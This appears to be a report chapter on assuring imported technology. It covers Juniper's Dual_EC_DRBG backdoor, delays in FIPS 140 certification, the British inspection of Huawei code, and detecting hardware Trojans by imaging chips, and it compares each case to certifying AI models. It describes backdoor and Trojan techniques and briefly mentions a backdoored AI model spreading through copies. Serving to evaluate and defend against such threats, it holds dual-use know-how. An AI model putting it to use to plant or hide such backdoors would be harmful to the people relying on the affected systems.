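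Juniper added Dual_EC_DRBG to ScreenOS in 2008, using its own *Q*. In 2013 it said this was safe because ScreenOS used Dual_EC_DRBG's output only to feed a second generator, ANSI X9.31, whose output an attacker could not trace back. The security policy for the FIPS validation listed only ANSI X9.31 and did not mention Dual_EC_DRBG.

Checkoway and colleagues found that the second generator never ran. Two parts of the program shared a counter. The first part filled a 32-byte buffer with output from Dual_EC_DRBG and left the counter at 32. The second part was supposed to overwrite the buffer with output from ANSI X9.31, but it stopped immediately because the counter was already at 32. ScreenOS therefore used the raw output of Dual_EC_DRBG. The firewall also sends a random number unencrypted at the start of each VPN connection, and the same 2008 release lengthened it from 20 bytes to 32. Since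 Dual_EC_DRBG produces 30 bytes at a time, an eavesdropper now saw one complete output and two bytes of the next, enough to recover the generator's state.

In 2012 someone replaced Juniper's *Q* with a different one. Anyone who knew the matching *d* could then read VPN traffic by passively intercepting it. Checkoway and colleagues showed that this was practical by putting their own *Q* into a NetScreen firewall and decrypting its connections. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that Juniper had added the generator at the Pentagon's insistence, and that hackers linked to the Chinese government had made the 2012 change. If that report is correct, a foreign government took over a weakness that one part of the American government had requested in equipment that other parts were using.

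The validation did not catch that the security policy omitted one of the product's generators and listed another that the product did not use. A known-answer test of ANSI X9.31 would not have exposed either discrepancy, because the routine worked correctly and the fault was in the code that should have called it. Checkoway and Matthew Green discovered a related problem in OpenSSL in 2013. The Dual_EC_DRBG in its validated module had passed the laboratory's tests but failed whenever an ordinary program tried to use it.

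The same could happen to the software around an AI model. A laboratory could thoroughly test the finance ministry's filter for bank account numbers in isolation and still miss that the system skips the filter for long letters. The laboratory would have to test the assembled system and trace each summary's path through the code.

### One build, one certificate

As under Common Criteria, a certificate covers only particular versions. Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3*, a supplier's guide to the current edition of the standard, advises customers to check that the certificate matches the exact software version they run, not just the product family. A security patch therefore creates the same problem as Infineon's patch for EUCLEAK. Until the corrected version passes, only the flawed one has a certificate, and under NIST's rule the corrected one formally offers no protection. The CMVP has a quicker route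 for fixes to publicly listed vulnerabilities, but the supplier still has to go through a laboratory and the reviewers. When OpenSSL learned of its broken generator, Marquess explained that changing a validated module took considerable expense and effort.

Lawlor (2025), in slides from a testing laboratory, put the time for a level 1 validation at about a year, of which testing took two to four months. In early 2026, NIST found that its 30 most recent validations had taken 348 days on average, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). One reason for the delays is that reviewers have traditionally read hundreds of pages of documents for each module. Another is that the NIST laboratory responsible for this work lost about 89 employees in a year and had 289 left.

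The queue is getting shorter. Lawlor counted 236 modules in process in September 2025, sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) shows 217 in August 2026, and NIST reported 181 on 30 November. Of the 172 modules that NIST listed by name that day, only 13 were waiting for a review to begin. Nine of these had been waiting for about a month or less, but the other four, storage drives from the South Korean company SK hynix, had been waiting since 2025. Roughly 70 modules were under review, and for another 70 or so, reviewers and laboratories were exchanging questions and answers. Much of the remaining delay seems to come after the review has started. NIST aims to finish a validation in days and is automating parts of the process.

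The module for Go, a programming language, shows how a wait of this length affects a product that changes often. Version 1.0.0 was in the queue by May 2025. It waited 200 days for a reviewer, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, and received its certificate about eleven months after it first appeared on the list. In the meantime, the CMVP clarified a rule about self-tests, and the module's maintainer, Geomys, had to amend the software. Geomys told customers in its *Go and FIPS 140 October update* (2025) that the amended module would still be called version 1.0.0, so the version number alone no longer identified the code. By the time Geomys announced the certificate in its *Go and FIPS 140 May update* (2026), Go had moved to a newer module, version 1.26.0, which had just joined the queue. That version was still in the question-and-answer stage in mid-November.

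AI developers also release new models every few months, not counting updates to hosted models and fine-tuned or compressed copies. If validation took eleven months, a ministry that insisted on a certified model would usually be running an old one. That may be acceptable for summarising letters, but it is harder to accept if the newer version fixes a security problem.

A certificate can also lose its standing when the product has not changed. FIPS 140-3 has replaced FIPS 140-2, and agencies could buy modules validated under the older standard for new systems only until 21 September 2026. Under the programme's rules, the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates then moved to a historical list. Agencies may keep these modules in existing systems, and NIST advised them to do so until replacements were available. But Lawlor notes that suppliers could no longer submit changes to these modules for validation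 under the old standard, so an agency that needs a validated fix has to move to a FIPS 140-3 module.

### When the mathematics changes

A module that does exactly what its certificate describes is still only as strong as its algorithms. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) explains that for many public-key methods, mathematicians can prove that any efficient way to break the method would also efficiently solve a particular mathematical problem. How hard that problem is remains an open question. Confidence that it is hard rests largely on capable people having tried to solve it and failed.

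Large quantum computers could break the public-key methods in common use, so governments are replacing them with post-quantum methods. NIST's main choices are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum attack that unreleased Claude models had found on some of these problems, as Otto (2026) describes in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*.

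The attack does not break either standard. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who had seen the results in advance, it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest versions, many more than the best earlier attacks. A lattice of this kind consists of components of size *n*. The attack matters because, for a fixed number of components, the number of operations it needs grows roughly as *n* to the power of log *n*, much more slowly than cryptographers had believed possible. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and become stronger by adding components, so the result does not directly apply to them. CIRG nevertheless expects researchers to improve the attack soon.

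On 3 December NIST (2026) stated that it had assessed Anthropic's results, remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to move to them faster. A day earlier, American security agencies had disclosed that AI companies had privately reported other discoveries, which affect some encryption now in use but pose no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The agencies did not name the algorithms. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that one of them was P-256, a NIST-approved elliptic curve used across much of the internet. Others have inferred the same from the NSA's advice, but Hurst points out that the NSA preferred larger curves before these discoveries.

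If the rumour is true, every validated module that uses P-256 is weaker than its buyers believed, yet each would still pass all its tests. The laboratories would have made no mistake, because their job is to check that a module carries out the algorithm correctly, not to assess the algorithm's strength.

CIRG recommends combining methods that rest on different mathematics, and designing systems so that their owners can replace an algorithm quickly. Validation makes quick replacement difficult. SafeLogic, an American supplier, submitted a module with ML-KEM and ML-DSA in May 2026 and expected its certificate before the end of the year (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*). At the end of November the CMVP was still reviewing the laboratory's answers to its questions.

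The certificates do help a government find the products that a new discovery affects, because they record which algorithms each module uses. When NIST stopped approving some older ways of encrypting keys at the end of 2017, the CMVP announced that it would move the certificates of modules that still used them to the historical list. Agencies could then look up which of their products needed replacing. A register of certified AI models could serve the same purpose if each entry named the model it was derived from. If someone discovered a backdoor in a widely copied model, a ministry could at least check whether any model it used was derived from that one.

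## Britain's examination of Huawei equipment

Under Common Criteria and FIPS 140, a laboratory examines one version of a product, and its work ends when it delivers its report. Britain took a different approach with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone and broadband network equipment. From 2010, a permanent team of British inspectors examined the company's products year after year, with access to its source code. The inspectors reported their findings to the government and the telephone companies but issued no certificates. From 2014, a board led by an intelligence official advised on how much confidence the findings justified.

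### An inspection centre that Huawei paid for

Huawei became prominent in Britain in 2004, when it won a large part in upgrading BT's network. It later won contracts with most of the other big operators. The government wanted some assurance about equipment on which the whole country would depend, and under a 2010 agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire.

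Huawei owned the centre, employed its staff and paid all its costs, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015*. But the staff had to be British nationals who could pass Developed Vetting, the security check for members of the intelligence services. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, sponsored their clearances. The centre's managing director until 2015 had worked at GCHQ for 40 years. Few people had the skills, could pass the vetting and were willing to work in Banbury. Some recruits resigned when they saw the security questionnaire. The centre had 25 staff in 2014 and 39 at the end of 2019.

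In June 2013, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee questioned whether the centre could be independent of Huawei's headquarters. It recommended that GCHQ employ the centre's staff or, at the very least, that the government strengthen its oversight. The government responded with *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), a review by the National Security Adviser. The review left the staff as Huawei employees, on the grounds that this was the best way to keep complete access to the company's products, code and engineers. It proposed an Oversight Board, which began work in 2014.

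Ciaran Martin of GCHQ chaired the Board, and a senior Huawei executive was his deputy. Civil servants and executives from BT and Vodafone also sat on it. The Board aimed for consensus, but GCHQ could settle any disagreement. GCHQ, and later its new cyber agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), also supervised the technical work. This meant deciding which products mattered to national security, approving each year's programme and reviewing the competence of the staff.

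The accountants Ernst & Young checked every year whether the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters. They never reported a major concern, but they found some lapses. Huawei's British management had been setting the inspectors' bonuses without asking the centre's own managers, and in 2019 three reports on minor flaws went to Huawei before the NCSC or the operators. The auditors did not assess the quality of the technical work, which was the NCSC's job.

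Huawei paid for its own examination, as suppliers usually do under Common Criteria. Unlike those suppliers, it could not choose a more lenient laboratory, because the NCSC would accept only this one.

### What the inspectors could read

An inspector can search source code for risky instructions, or trace how the program would handle a malformed incoming message. The centre wrote its own software to scan Huawei's code because nobody could read all of it by hand. It examined products both on their own and as parts of a particular operator's network. It completed five product evaluations in 2014 and 42 in 2019. By then it was meeting the NCSC's target of examining every relevant product at least once every two years.

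When the inspectors found a flaw, they reported it to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, they could withhold the details from Huawei until the British side had protected itself, as happened in 2019.

For years, however, the inspectors did not have all the code. A team at Huawei's headquarters extracted only the parts for features that British operators had bought and sent those to Banbury. In December 2016 Huawei promised to provide the full code, and it did so during 2017. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* records that every new package contained more code than the one it replaced.

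In 2015 the Board told ministers that the centre had met its obligation to provide assurance that any risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". Its 2016 and 2017 reports repeated this conclusion, although the Board knew about the missing code when it wrote the 2017 report. All three conclusions therefore rested partly on inspections of incomplete source code.

### From the code they read to the program that runs

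The equipment in a telephone exchange runs a binary, a string of machine instructions that a program called a compiler produces from source code. A supplier could show inspectors complete, clean source code but ship a binary made from different code, whether through dishonesty or carelessness. A code review like the one the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky has offered governments is worth much less if nobody can rule this out.

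The check that rules it out is called binary equivalence. It works as follows:

1. The supplier hands over the full source code of one version, together with the compiler, the other tools and the settings it used to build the program.
2. The inspectors build the program themselves, on their own computers.
3. They compare their binary with the one the supplier ships.
4. They track down the cause of every difference.
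5. They confirm that the operator has installed the binary they compared.

The two binaries need not be identical, since a compiler may insert details such as the date or the name of the folder it worked in. These differences are harmless, but the inspectors have to explain every difference they find, because changing a few bytes can be enough to make a program skip a password check. A successful comparison establishes only that the inspectors read the right source code, not that the program is any good.

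HCSEC first attempted this in 2011 and failed because the code it had received was incomplete. Once it had the full code, the way Huawei built its software became the obstacle. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* describes build computers that held old source code and the remains of earlier builds. Some of the compilers were long out of support. Some could produce different binaries from the same source code, or changed their output depending on the machine's settings. Components with the same version number contained different code. The inspectors could not recreate many of these conditions in Banbury, and it is doubtful whether Huawei could reliably have rebuilt its own products.

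In mid-2018 the Board reported success with one of the four products in a trial, a piece of broadband equipment, and expected to cover everything in British networks by mid-2020. A year later no operator had been able to install the version that passed, because it depended on other software versions their networks did not have. The NCSC and the centre now doubted the exercise was worth continuing. They thought Huawei should redesign its build process from scratch, after which equivalence would be easy to demonstrate.

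The work continued, and by the end of 2019 the centre had verified eight builds, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*. Huawei provided eight suitable builds in 2020 and promised the same for all official releases of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020. But the NCSC still regarded this as a special project for one country rather than part of Huawei's routine production, and doubted that it would last. The centre also had to analyse each of the five versions of Huawei's 5G base station that Britain's four mobile operators were using in 2019. Huawei stated that they all came from one global product line, but the NCSC had no evidence of this, so it could not rely on examinations in other countries.

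### Limited assurance

In July 2018 the Board changed its advice, saying it could give "only limited assurance" that Britain had sufficiently mitigated the risks from Huawei's equipment. One reason was that examiners could not confirm that the running program matched the source code. Another was an ageing operating system, bought from an outside supplier, that ran on a very large number of circuit boards. The supplier would end mainstream support in 2020, years before many of the products were due to go out of service. The system also kept all its programs in a single shared memory, so an attacker who broke into one could reach all the others.

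The Board repeated its verdict in March 2019 and published much more of the evidence. The centre had compared two versions of the software for Huawei's 4G base station, and the later one was supposed to include the company's improvements. One test examined how the software used OpenSSL, the encryption library that had the Heartbleed flaw. A well-run project keeps one up-to-date copy of the library. The earlier version of the base station software contained 70 complete copies of four OpenSSL versions, 304 partial copies of 14 versions, and fragments of ten versions. Whenever someone discovers a flaw in OpenSSL, the manufacturer has to find and fix every copy that contains it.

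The later version was tidier, with six complete copies of OpenSSL and 17 partial ones, though the fragments remained. It also still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating from 2006.

The inspectors also counted how often the program copied data without checking that the data would fit in the space reserved for it. Data that are too long spill into neighbouring memory, and an attacker can sometimes use this to take control of the machine. Safe versions of the copying functions check the length first. Huawei's rules had required secure coding since 2013. On a circuit board that handles traffic from the public, the centre found more than 5,000 calls to safe functions for copying memory and more than 600 to unsafe ones. For copying text, it found more than 1,400 safe calls and more than 400 unsafe ones.

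Some programmers had redefined the name of a safe function so that it called an unsafe one. Anyone who read the code, or scanned it for forbidden names, would have seen the safe name. The Board thought some developers might be deliberately disguising unsafe code instead of correcting it. The centre got its counts from the binary, where such renaming has no effect.

In 2018 the inspectors told British operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. Huawei accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on changing how it developed software. The Board welcomed the money but noted that it had seen no plan for the changes. In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in Huawei's broadband equipment, and operators had to take what the Board called "extraordinary action". Huawei repaired the flaws on time, but the repair added a command that switched off other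 layers of protection.

Progress was faster where the NCSC and the operators had agreed a specific task. By the end of 2019, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17 percent of the boards with the old operating system. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*, a quarter of the original number still needed work a year later, and Huawei had fixed all the vulnerabilities that the centre reported in 2020. The report found no overall improvement in software quality.

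### Carelessness or sabotage

In both 2019 and 2020, the NCSC attributed these defects to poor basic engineering. It did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them. The wide spread of the problems supports this view. A saboteur needs only one good flaw and has no reason to leave 304 partial copies of an encryption library in the software, since the copies mainly make extra work for the manufacturer.

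Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, said in April 2019 that the Board's report confirmed the company's equipment had no backdoors (Huawei, 2019). His claim went beyond what the Board had written. The Board had passed on the NCSC's opinion about what caused the defects inspectors found, and that opinion did not cover whether they had missed anything.

Bad code also makes the question harder to answer, because a deliberate flaw among hundreds of accidental ones could look like a forgotten length check. A hostile state would hardly need to plant a flaw anyway. The NCSC warned that a range of attackers could exploit the existing flaws, and a Chinese agency that knew about them could have been among those attackers. A buyer who worries about espionage therefore has reason to care about ordinary code quality, even if every programmer at the supplier is honest.

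### How American sanctions ended the arrangement

The unfavourable reports did not lead Britain to ban Huawei. In January 2020 the government excluded "high risk" suppliers from the most sensitive core of 5G networks and capped their share of the access network, which connects phones to the core, at 35 percent. Under advice the NCSC (2020) published the same day, operators could use such a supplier only if the agency had designed and was overseeing a plan to manage the risk. Only Huawei had such a plan, and the centre in Banbury was a fundamental part of it.

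The United States had already put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, which restricted the company's access to American technology. The effect on British networks was limited at first because the restrictions generally covered only goods with more than 25 percent American content, and because Huawei had stockpiled parts and could replace many American chips with its own designs. The centre was also on the list because it was part of Huawei's British company, and it had trouble obtaining some testing tools.

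In May 2020 the United States tightened its restrictions on Huawei. According to the NCSC's analysis that July, the new rule covered chips that Huawei had designed if they were made, anywhere in the world, with equipment derived from controlled American technology. The rule set no minimum share of American content. Since nearly all advanced chip factories use American tools, Huawei would probably lose its supply of processors.

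The rule also appeared to stop Huawei from sending designs and binaries to its own inspection centre. That problem had a legal solution. In November 2020 the centre moved to a separate company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which was not on the list.

The change in the products was more serious. Huawei could try to fit other companies' processors into equipment designed for its own, which the NCSC considered risky given the company's record. Or it could build chips without American technology, but it would first have to recreate design software and factory equipment that had taken others decades to develop. The inspectors would then have had to examine these new tools as well as the products, with a staff of about 40 and little prospect of hiring many more. The NCSC concluded that gaining confidence in the redesigned equipment would be extremely challenging and that "it may be impossible".

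The centre's past work could not provide assurance about equipment that did not exist yet. The Board believed that even limited assurance about existing equipment had been possible only because British inspectors knew its defects fairly well.

On 14 July 2020 the UK government announced in *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020) that operators could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and had to remove all of it from 5G networks by the end of 2027. Fibre broadband operators got a transition period because excluding Huawei immediately would have left them with a single established supplier. The centre continued to examine the equipment already in use.

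*The UK's New Way on Huawei*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, stressed that the new technical advice concerned whether Huawei could still function as a supplier and did not reflect a changed view of China's intentions. That concern explains the ban on redesigned products well, but it is a weaker explanation for removing older 5G equipment, which the NCSC was still willing to cover. The agency had warned that further sanctions might one day stop Huawei from maintaining the older equipment, but it also judged that quickly removing Huawei from all British networks would be more dangerous than leaving it in place. Politics, including American pressure, probably played some part in the decision on older equipment.

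### Did the centre fail?

British officials first demanded in 2010 that Huawei properly control its software versions and build tools, and inspectors were still finding the same problems in 2018. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) had described many of them in a 2016 report, which Huawei rejected. Some serious vulnerabilities that the centre reported in one version of a product reappeared in the next. For three years, the HCSEC Oversight Board gave ministers a more favourable verdict than the inspectors' access to the code could support.

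The centre also could not stop a sale by itself. One operator installed a Huawei system for handling text messages despite problems the inspectors had found. It expected to upgrade soon to a version they could evaluate, but had not done so by the time of the 2018 report.

The NCSC, however, called the discovery of these problems "an indication of the model working properly" in 2019 and 2020. The Board, which included Huawei executives, was unanimous in telling ministers plainly that nobody could give them full assurance. Operators learned of hundreds of flaws and could repair them or shield the equipment. As far as the NCSC knew, no attacker had exploited the vulnerabilities in Britain by 2020. The government also knew the products well enough to order specific repairs, which it did in 2019.

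The centre's inspection eventually succeeded, and it produced more useful information than the certificates on Infineon's flawed chips. A certifier has to pass or fail a product, whereas the Board could tell ministers how much confidence it had and what was missing. But the inspectors could not make Huawei a better engineering company. The British approach assumed from the start that the supplier followed good industry practice, and by the time this turned out to be false, the equipment was already in networks across the country. If the Board had insisted on binary equivalence before operators installed anything, it would have discovered the problem with the source code several years earlier.

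### Inspection with AI

Inspectors today would have better tools, because AI models can now audit source code and find flaws even in mature programs that many people have checked.

An AI system would have helped the inspectors in Banbury, where the scale and complexity of Huawei's products were among their greatest challenges. It could have read all five versions of the 5G base station, traced each renamed function to what it really called, and proposed explanations for the differences between two binaries for the inspectors to check. With that help, a team of 40 might also have covered the redesigned equipment, although the NCSC's doubts concerned new chips and factory tools as well as software.

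But the centre was already good at finding flaws. It had more trouble getting complete code and getting Huawei to change its habits, and AI auditing does little to solve either problem. Auditors would also need a suitable model. Huawei allowed its source code into the building only after approving the security of the premises, so it is very unlikely to have agreed to let inspectors send the code to a hosted model. They would have had to run a model locally, quite possibly an imported one, and would have needed a reason to trust its findings about other imported technology.

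### Are weights like source code?

A developer that publishes a model's weights is being less open than Huawei was with its source code, because weights are more like a binary. A training program produces them from data, much as a compiler produces a binary from source code. An inspector would most like to read the data and the training program, but developers of open-weight models seldom publish both in full.

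Weights are also much harder to read than a binary. The centre could count 600 unsafe calls in a finished program because every machine instruction has a documented meaning. A single weight has no meaning of its own but contributes slightly to many of the model's answers, and nobody has a list of forbidden patterns to search for. Even with the complete file, the finance ministry therefore knows less about how its model works than HCSEC knew about a Huawei base station.

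The closest equivalent of binary equivalence would be to repeat the training run, which is rarely affordable. Another British method would transfer more easily. At a meeting in Shanghai in June 2018, NCSC staff listened to Huawei's account of how it managed software components, then chose OpenSSL themselves and had engineers query the live development database in front of them. The results showed that Huawei permitted an unmanageable number of OpenSSL versions, including some with known flaws. Inspectors at an AI developer could similarly choose a set of training data and ask to see where it came from, who had been able to alter it and which models had been trained on it. They could do this without understanding the models' weights, and poor answers would justify giving only limited assurance.

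Huawei accepted such visits because it wanted to keep selling to British operators, an incentive that the developer of a free model lacks. The finance ministry has one advantage over the telephone companies, because its local copy needs no spare parts and would keep working if sanctions cut off the developer. The next version might be made with different chips and data and a different training program, so the inspectors would have to start again.

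## Checking imported chips against their design

The inspectors in Banbury read Huawei's source code, but that code runs on chips. A malicious change to a chip can defeat the protections in the software, and the owner can't repair it with an update. Inspectors do have one advantage with chips, because they can check the finished product point by point against the designer's detailed drawing of the circuit.

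### From the drawing to the device

Most companies that design chips do not own an advanced factory. Their engineers decide what the chip should do, buy ready-made blocks for common functions from other firms, and use design software to turn everything into a layout, a file that gives the shape and position of every part. They send the layout to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. The foundry turns it into masks, which work like stencils, and uses them to build the circuit in layers on discs of silicon. The foundry or another firm then cuts the discs into chips, seals each chip in a package, tests it and loads any secret keys. Distributors ship the chips to the companies that build them into products.

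A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit, which might leak a key or shut the device down on a signal. The NIST paper *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025) concludes that an attacker can add one only before the chip is packaged. It considers a malicious designer more dangerous than a malicious manufacturer. The designer knows the chip well enough to choose a trigger that almost never occurs by chance, whereas the manufacturer has to add parts to a finished layout, where they are easier to find. After packaging, a dishonest dealer can sell counterfeits or chips salvaged from discarded equipment, and someone with access to a shipment can swap its contents.

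Experts disagree about how exposed the foundry is. In 2023 a panel of 27 specialists under the US Air Force's chief scientist rated the making of masks and wafers (the silicon discs) as the least vulnerable stage for advanced chips, because a change there would be extremely hard to hide. Coleman (2023), in *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort*, lists design, packaging, testing and configuration among the most vulnerable stages. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, are less confident about the foundry. They argue that one employee with access to the layout file could swap a few parts in it, and normal production would then build the altered design into the chips.

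### Controlling the makers

The United States first tried to solve the problem by choosing who made its chips. In 2004 the Department of Defense and the NSA started the Trusted Foundry Program and gave IBM a contract as the only supplier of advanced chips. *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (Mak, 2015), testimony from Congress's audit office, explains that the program established trust by assessing the people and processes involved. Factories and staff needed security clearances. By August 2014 the department had accredited 64 suppliers, but only IBM offered the most advanced technology.

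That October, IBM announced it was giving up chip manufacturing. It paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over the business. GlobalFoundries was an American-based company whose main investor was the government of the United Arab Emirates. Mak reported that the department had no near-term alternative.

The industry labels each generation of chip technology in nanometres, and a smaller number generally means smaller parts and better performance. *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Blessing, 2025) reports that GlobalFoundries stopped pursuing anything below 12 nanometres in 2018. The department accredited the company's 12-nanometre process only in March 2023, and at that time had no plan to accredit anything more advanced. Factories in Taiwan and South Korea were already making 3-nanometre chips by then.

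The programme cost $49 million in 2016 and $53 million in 2017, according to the Defense Logistics Agency's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017). The sums have since grown. In 2023 the government awarded GlobalFoundries a 10-year, $3.1 billion contract for chips of 12 nanometres and larger, according to I-Connect007's *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract*. In 2024 the department awarded Intel $3 billion for more advanced chips. Even so, Coleman's panel found that the vast majority of the department's chip purchases did not go through the trusted suppliers, because most of the chips in its equipment are ordinary commercial products.

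The panel also found that the Trusted Foundry mainly kept classified designs from leaking. It was reasonable to assume that staff with clearances had not sabotaged the chips, but impossible to prove.

In 2020 the department began moving towards what it called quantifiable assurance, which relies on data from the factory. Modern chip plants record nearly every production step for quality control. Analysts can search these records for an unexplained delay, during which someone might have tampered with a batch, or for signs that the factory treated a batch differently from others. Factory staff would not need security clearances, so the department could use ordinary commercial factories that agreed to share their data.

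Progress was slow. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) reports that the department missed a January 2021 legal deadline for the new standards and that the NSA declined to help lead the work. Coleman's panel supported the idea but objected to the name, because assurance "cannot be measured or quantified" and people have to judge it from evidence. The department's current instruction, *DoDI 5200.50* (2025), refers to "evidence-based assurance" and also keeps the trusted suppliers.

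Most importing countries would struggle to copy either approach. They cannot vet a foreign factory's staff, and they buy too few chips to make the factory hand over its production data. But they can open up the chips they receive.

### Forty changes among 3.4 million cells

The most informative public test of such an inspection is *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2023 study by Puschner, Moos and colleagues in Germany and Belgium. They examined chips from four generations, from 90 down to 28 nanometres. The logic in such chips consists of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform a simple operation. Filler cells, which do no computing, occupy the gaps. An attacker could replace a filler cell with a working cell, or one working cell with another.

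Thorben Moos, who played the attacker, had designed the four chips during his doctorate and had both the layouts and the finished chips. He could not alter the chips after manufacture, so he altered the layouts, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. He changed ten cells at random positions in each layout file. Each chip then differed from its file in ten places, as if a foundry had tampered with it, and his colleagues had to find the differences without knowing where to look.

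They ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip to expose the lowest layer, which contains the cells. An electron microscope then took several thousand overlapping pictures. A program stitched these together, lined them up with the layout and cut out every cell. Where the layout showed a filler, the program searched for vias, which are tiny metal connections that appear as bright spots, because a filler has none. It compared each working cell with another cell of the same type on the same chip.

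| Generation | Cells | Added cells found | Exchanged cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all exchanged cells on the 28-nanometre chip, which had the poorest pictures. The 517 false alarms came to one for every 6,600 cells, few enough for a person to check by eye. Dust and debris caused 161 of them, and on the smallest chip a hair could hide a whole row of cells.

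### Cells that look the same

A real attacker would not choose cells at random, so Dorschel and colleagues used the same pictures to find out which exchanges would be hardest to see. They first improved the detection method with a program that combined 50 examples of each cell type into an accurate map of its vias, then checked whether any cell on the chip matched another type better than its own. It found all 24 exchanged cells, including the three that the first team had missed. False alarms for exchanged cells fell from 343 to 91 on the 28-nanometre chip, but rose from 6 to more than 5,000 on the 65-nanometre chip because the program misclassified bright blemishes in the pictures as vias.

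The researchers then compared the different types of cell. Each of the four cell libraries contained at least one pair that did different things but looked the same or almost the same. Usually one cell's output was the opposite of the other's. An XOR cell, for example, outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR cell outputs 1 when they are equal. The 28-nanometre library had five pairs with identical via patterns.

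To show what an attacker could do with such a pair, Dorschel and colleagues laid out a small processor and swapped two of its cells in the 28-nanometre version and three in a 65-nanometre version. The processor then treated every program as fully privileged, so any application could read secret keys. They did not manufacture the altered processor, but pictures like those in the 2023 study would not have revealed the change. The score of 37 out of 40 is therefore little evidence of how well an inspection would work against a skilled attacker.

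Better microscopes would help only partly, because the cells in these pairs have nearly the same shape. Some techniques can reveal differences in the chemical treatment of the silicon, but they are expensive to apply across a whole chip. Changing the design is much cheaper. When the researchers set their design software to avoid the nine types of cell in the five identical-looking pairs, the 28-nanometre processor grew by 0.013 percent and used 0.022 percent more power. An attacker at the foundry could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would look different from the cell it replaced. A government can ask for this precaution when it commissions its own chip, but a finished chip will have it only if the designer chose to include it.

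### One chip destroyed, the rest unexamined

The chips in the 2023 study had only one or two square millimetres to examine. At the pace achieved on the 28-nanometre chip, one microscope would need about five months for 100 square millimetres, roughly the size of a phone's main processor. More detailed pictures take longer. The University of Florida's *Trojan Scanner* (2021) gives almost 31 days for a chip 1.5 millimetres on each side at the finest setting. The analysis is less demanding than the imaging, and Dorschel and colleagues ran theirs on a laptop.

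Steffen Becker, who worked on both studies, told COMPAMED, a trade fair for medical technology suppliers, that a better microscope would cost millions of dollars. He thought the procedure was worthwhile only when there was already a concrete suspicion. The procedure also destroys the chip, so nobody can use a chip that has passed. Becker proposes examining a few randomly chosen chips from each production batch.

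Whether inspecting a few chips is enough depends on where the tampering took place. If someone altered the layout or the masks, every chip made from them has the same change, and a single sample could reveal it. If someone swapped one chip in a thousand during shipping, an inspector who examined 20 random chips would have only a 2 percent chance of picking an altered one, and would need to examine about 3,000 for a 95 percent chance. An attacker targeting one ministry could also send altered chips only there, and inspections of everyone else's deliveries would find nothing. The ministry should therefore take samples from its own deliveries and not let the supplier choose them.

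A method that left the chip intact would avoid this problem. X-rays can already image a chip's interior in three dimensions, but at the necessary resolution they require a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator. Infrared cameras are far simpler but cannot show enough detail. Another possibility is to document each chip's route. *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST* (Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi, 2026) presents work with industry on tracing chips from design to use. Good records could link a delivered chip to the batch that inspectors sampled, but only if nobody could copy a genuine chip's identity onto a fake.

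### When the drawing is the problem

Puschner and colleagues assumed that the original layout was free of backdoors, as did Dorschel and colleagues. This assumption excludes dishonest employees at the design company, compromised design software and malicious blocks bought from other firms. Yet according to both the NIST paper and Coleman's panel, some of the greatest danger is at the design stage. If the layout contains a Trojan, a chip made faithfully from it will match everywhere and pass. Similarly, FIPS 140 laboratories approved modules that correctly implemented the suspicious Dual_EC_DRBG.

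Comparing images of a chip with its layout is of limited use to an importing government. The method suits a design company that distrusts its foundry, because the company knows its own layout. A government that distrusts the design company would have to ask that company for the layout, which is usually a trade secret. Even a perfect match would show only that the foundry had built what the company wanted.

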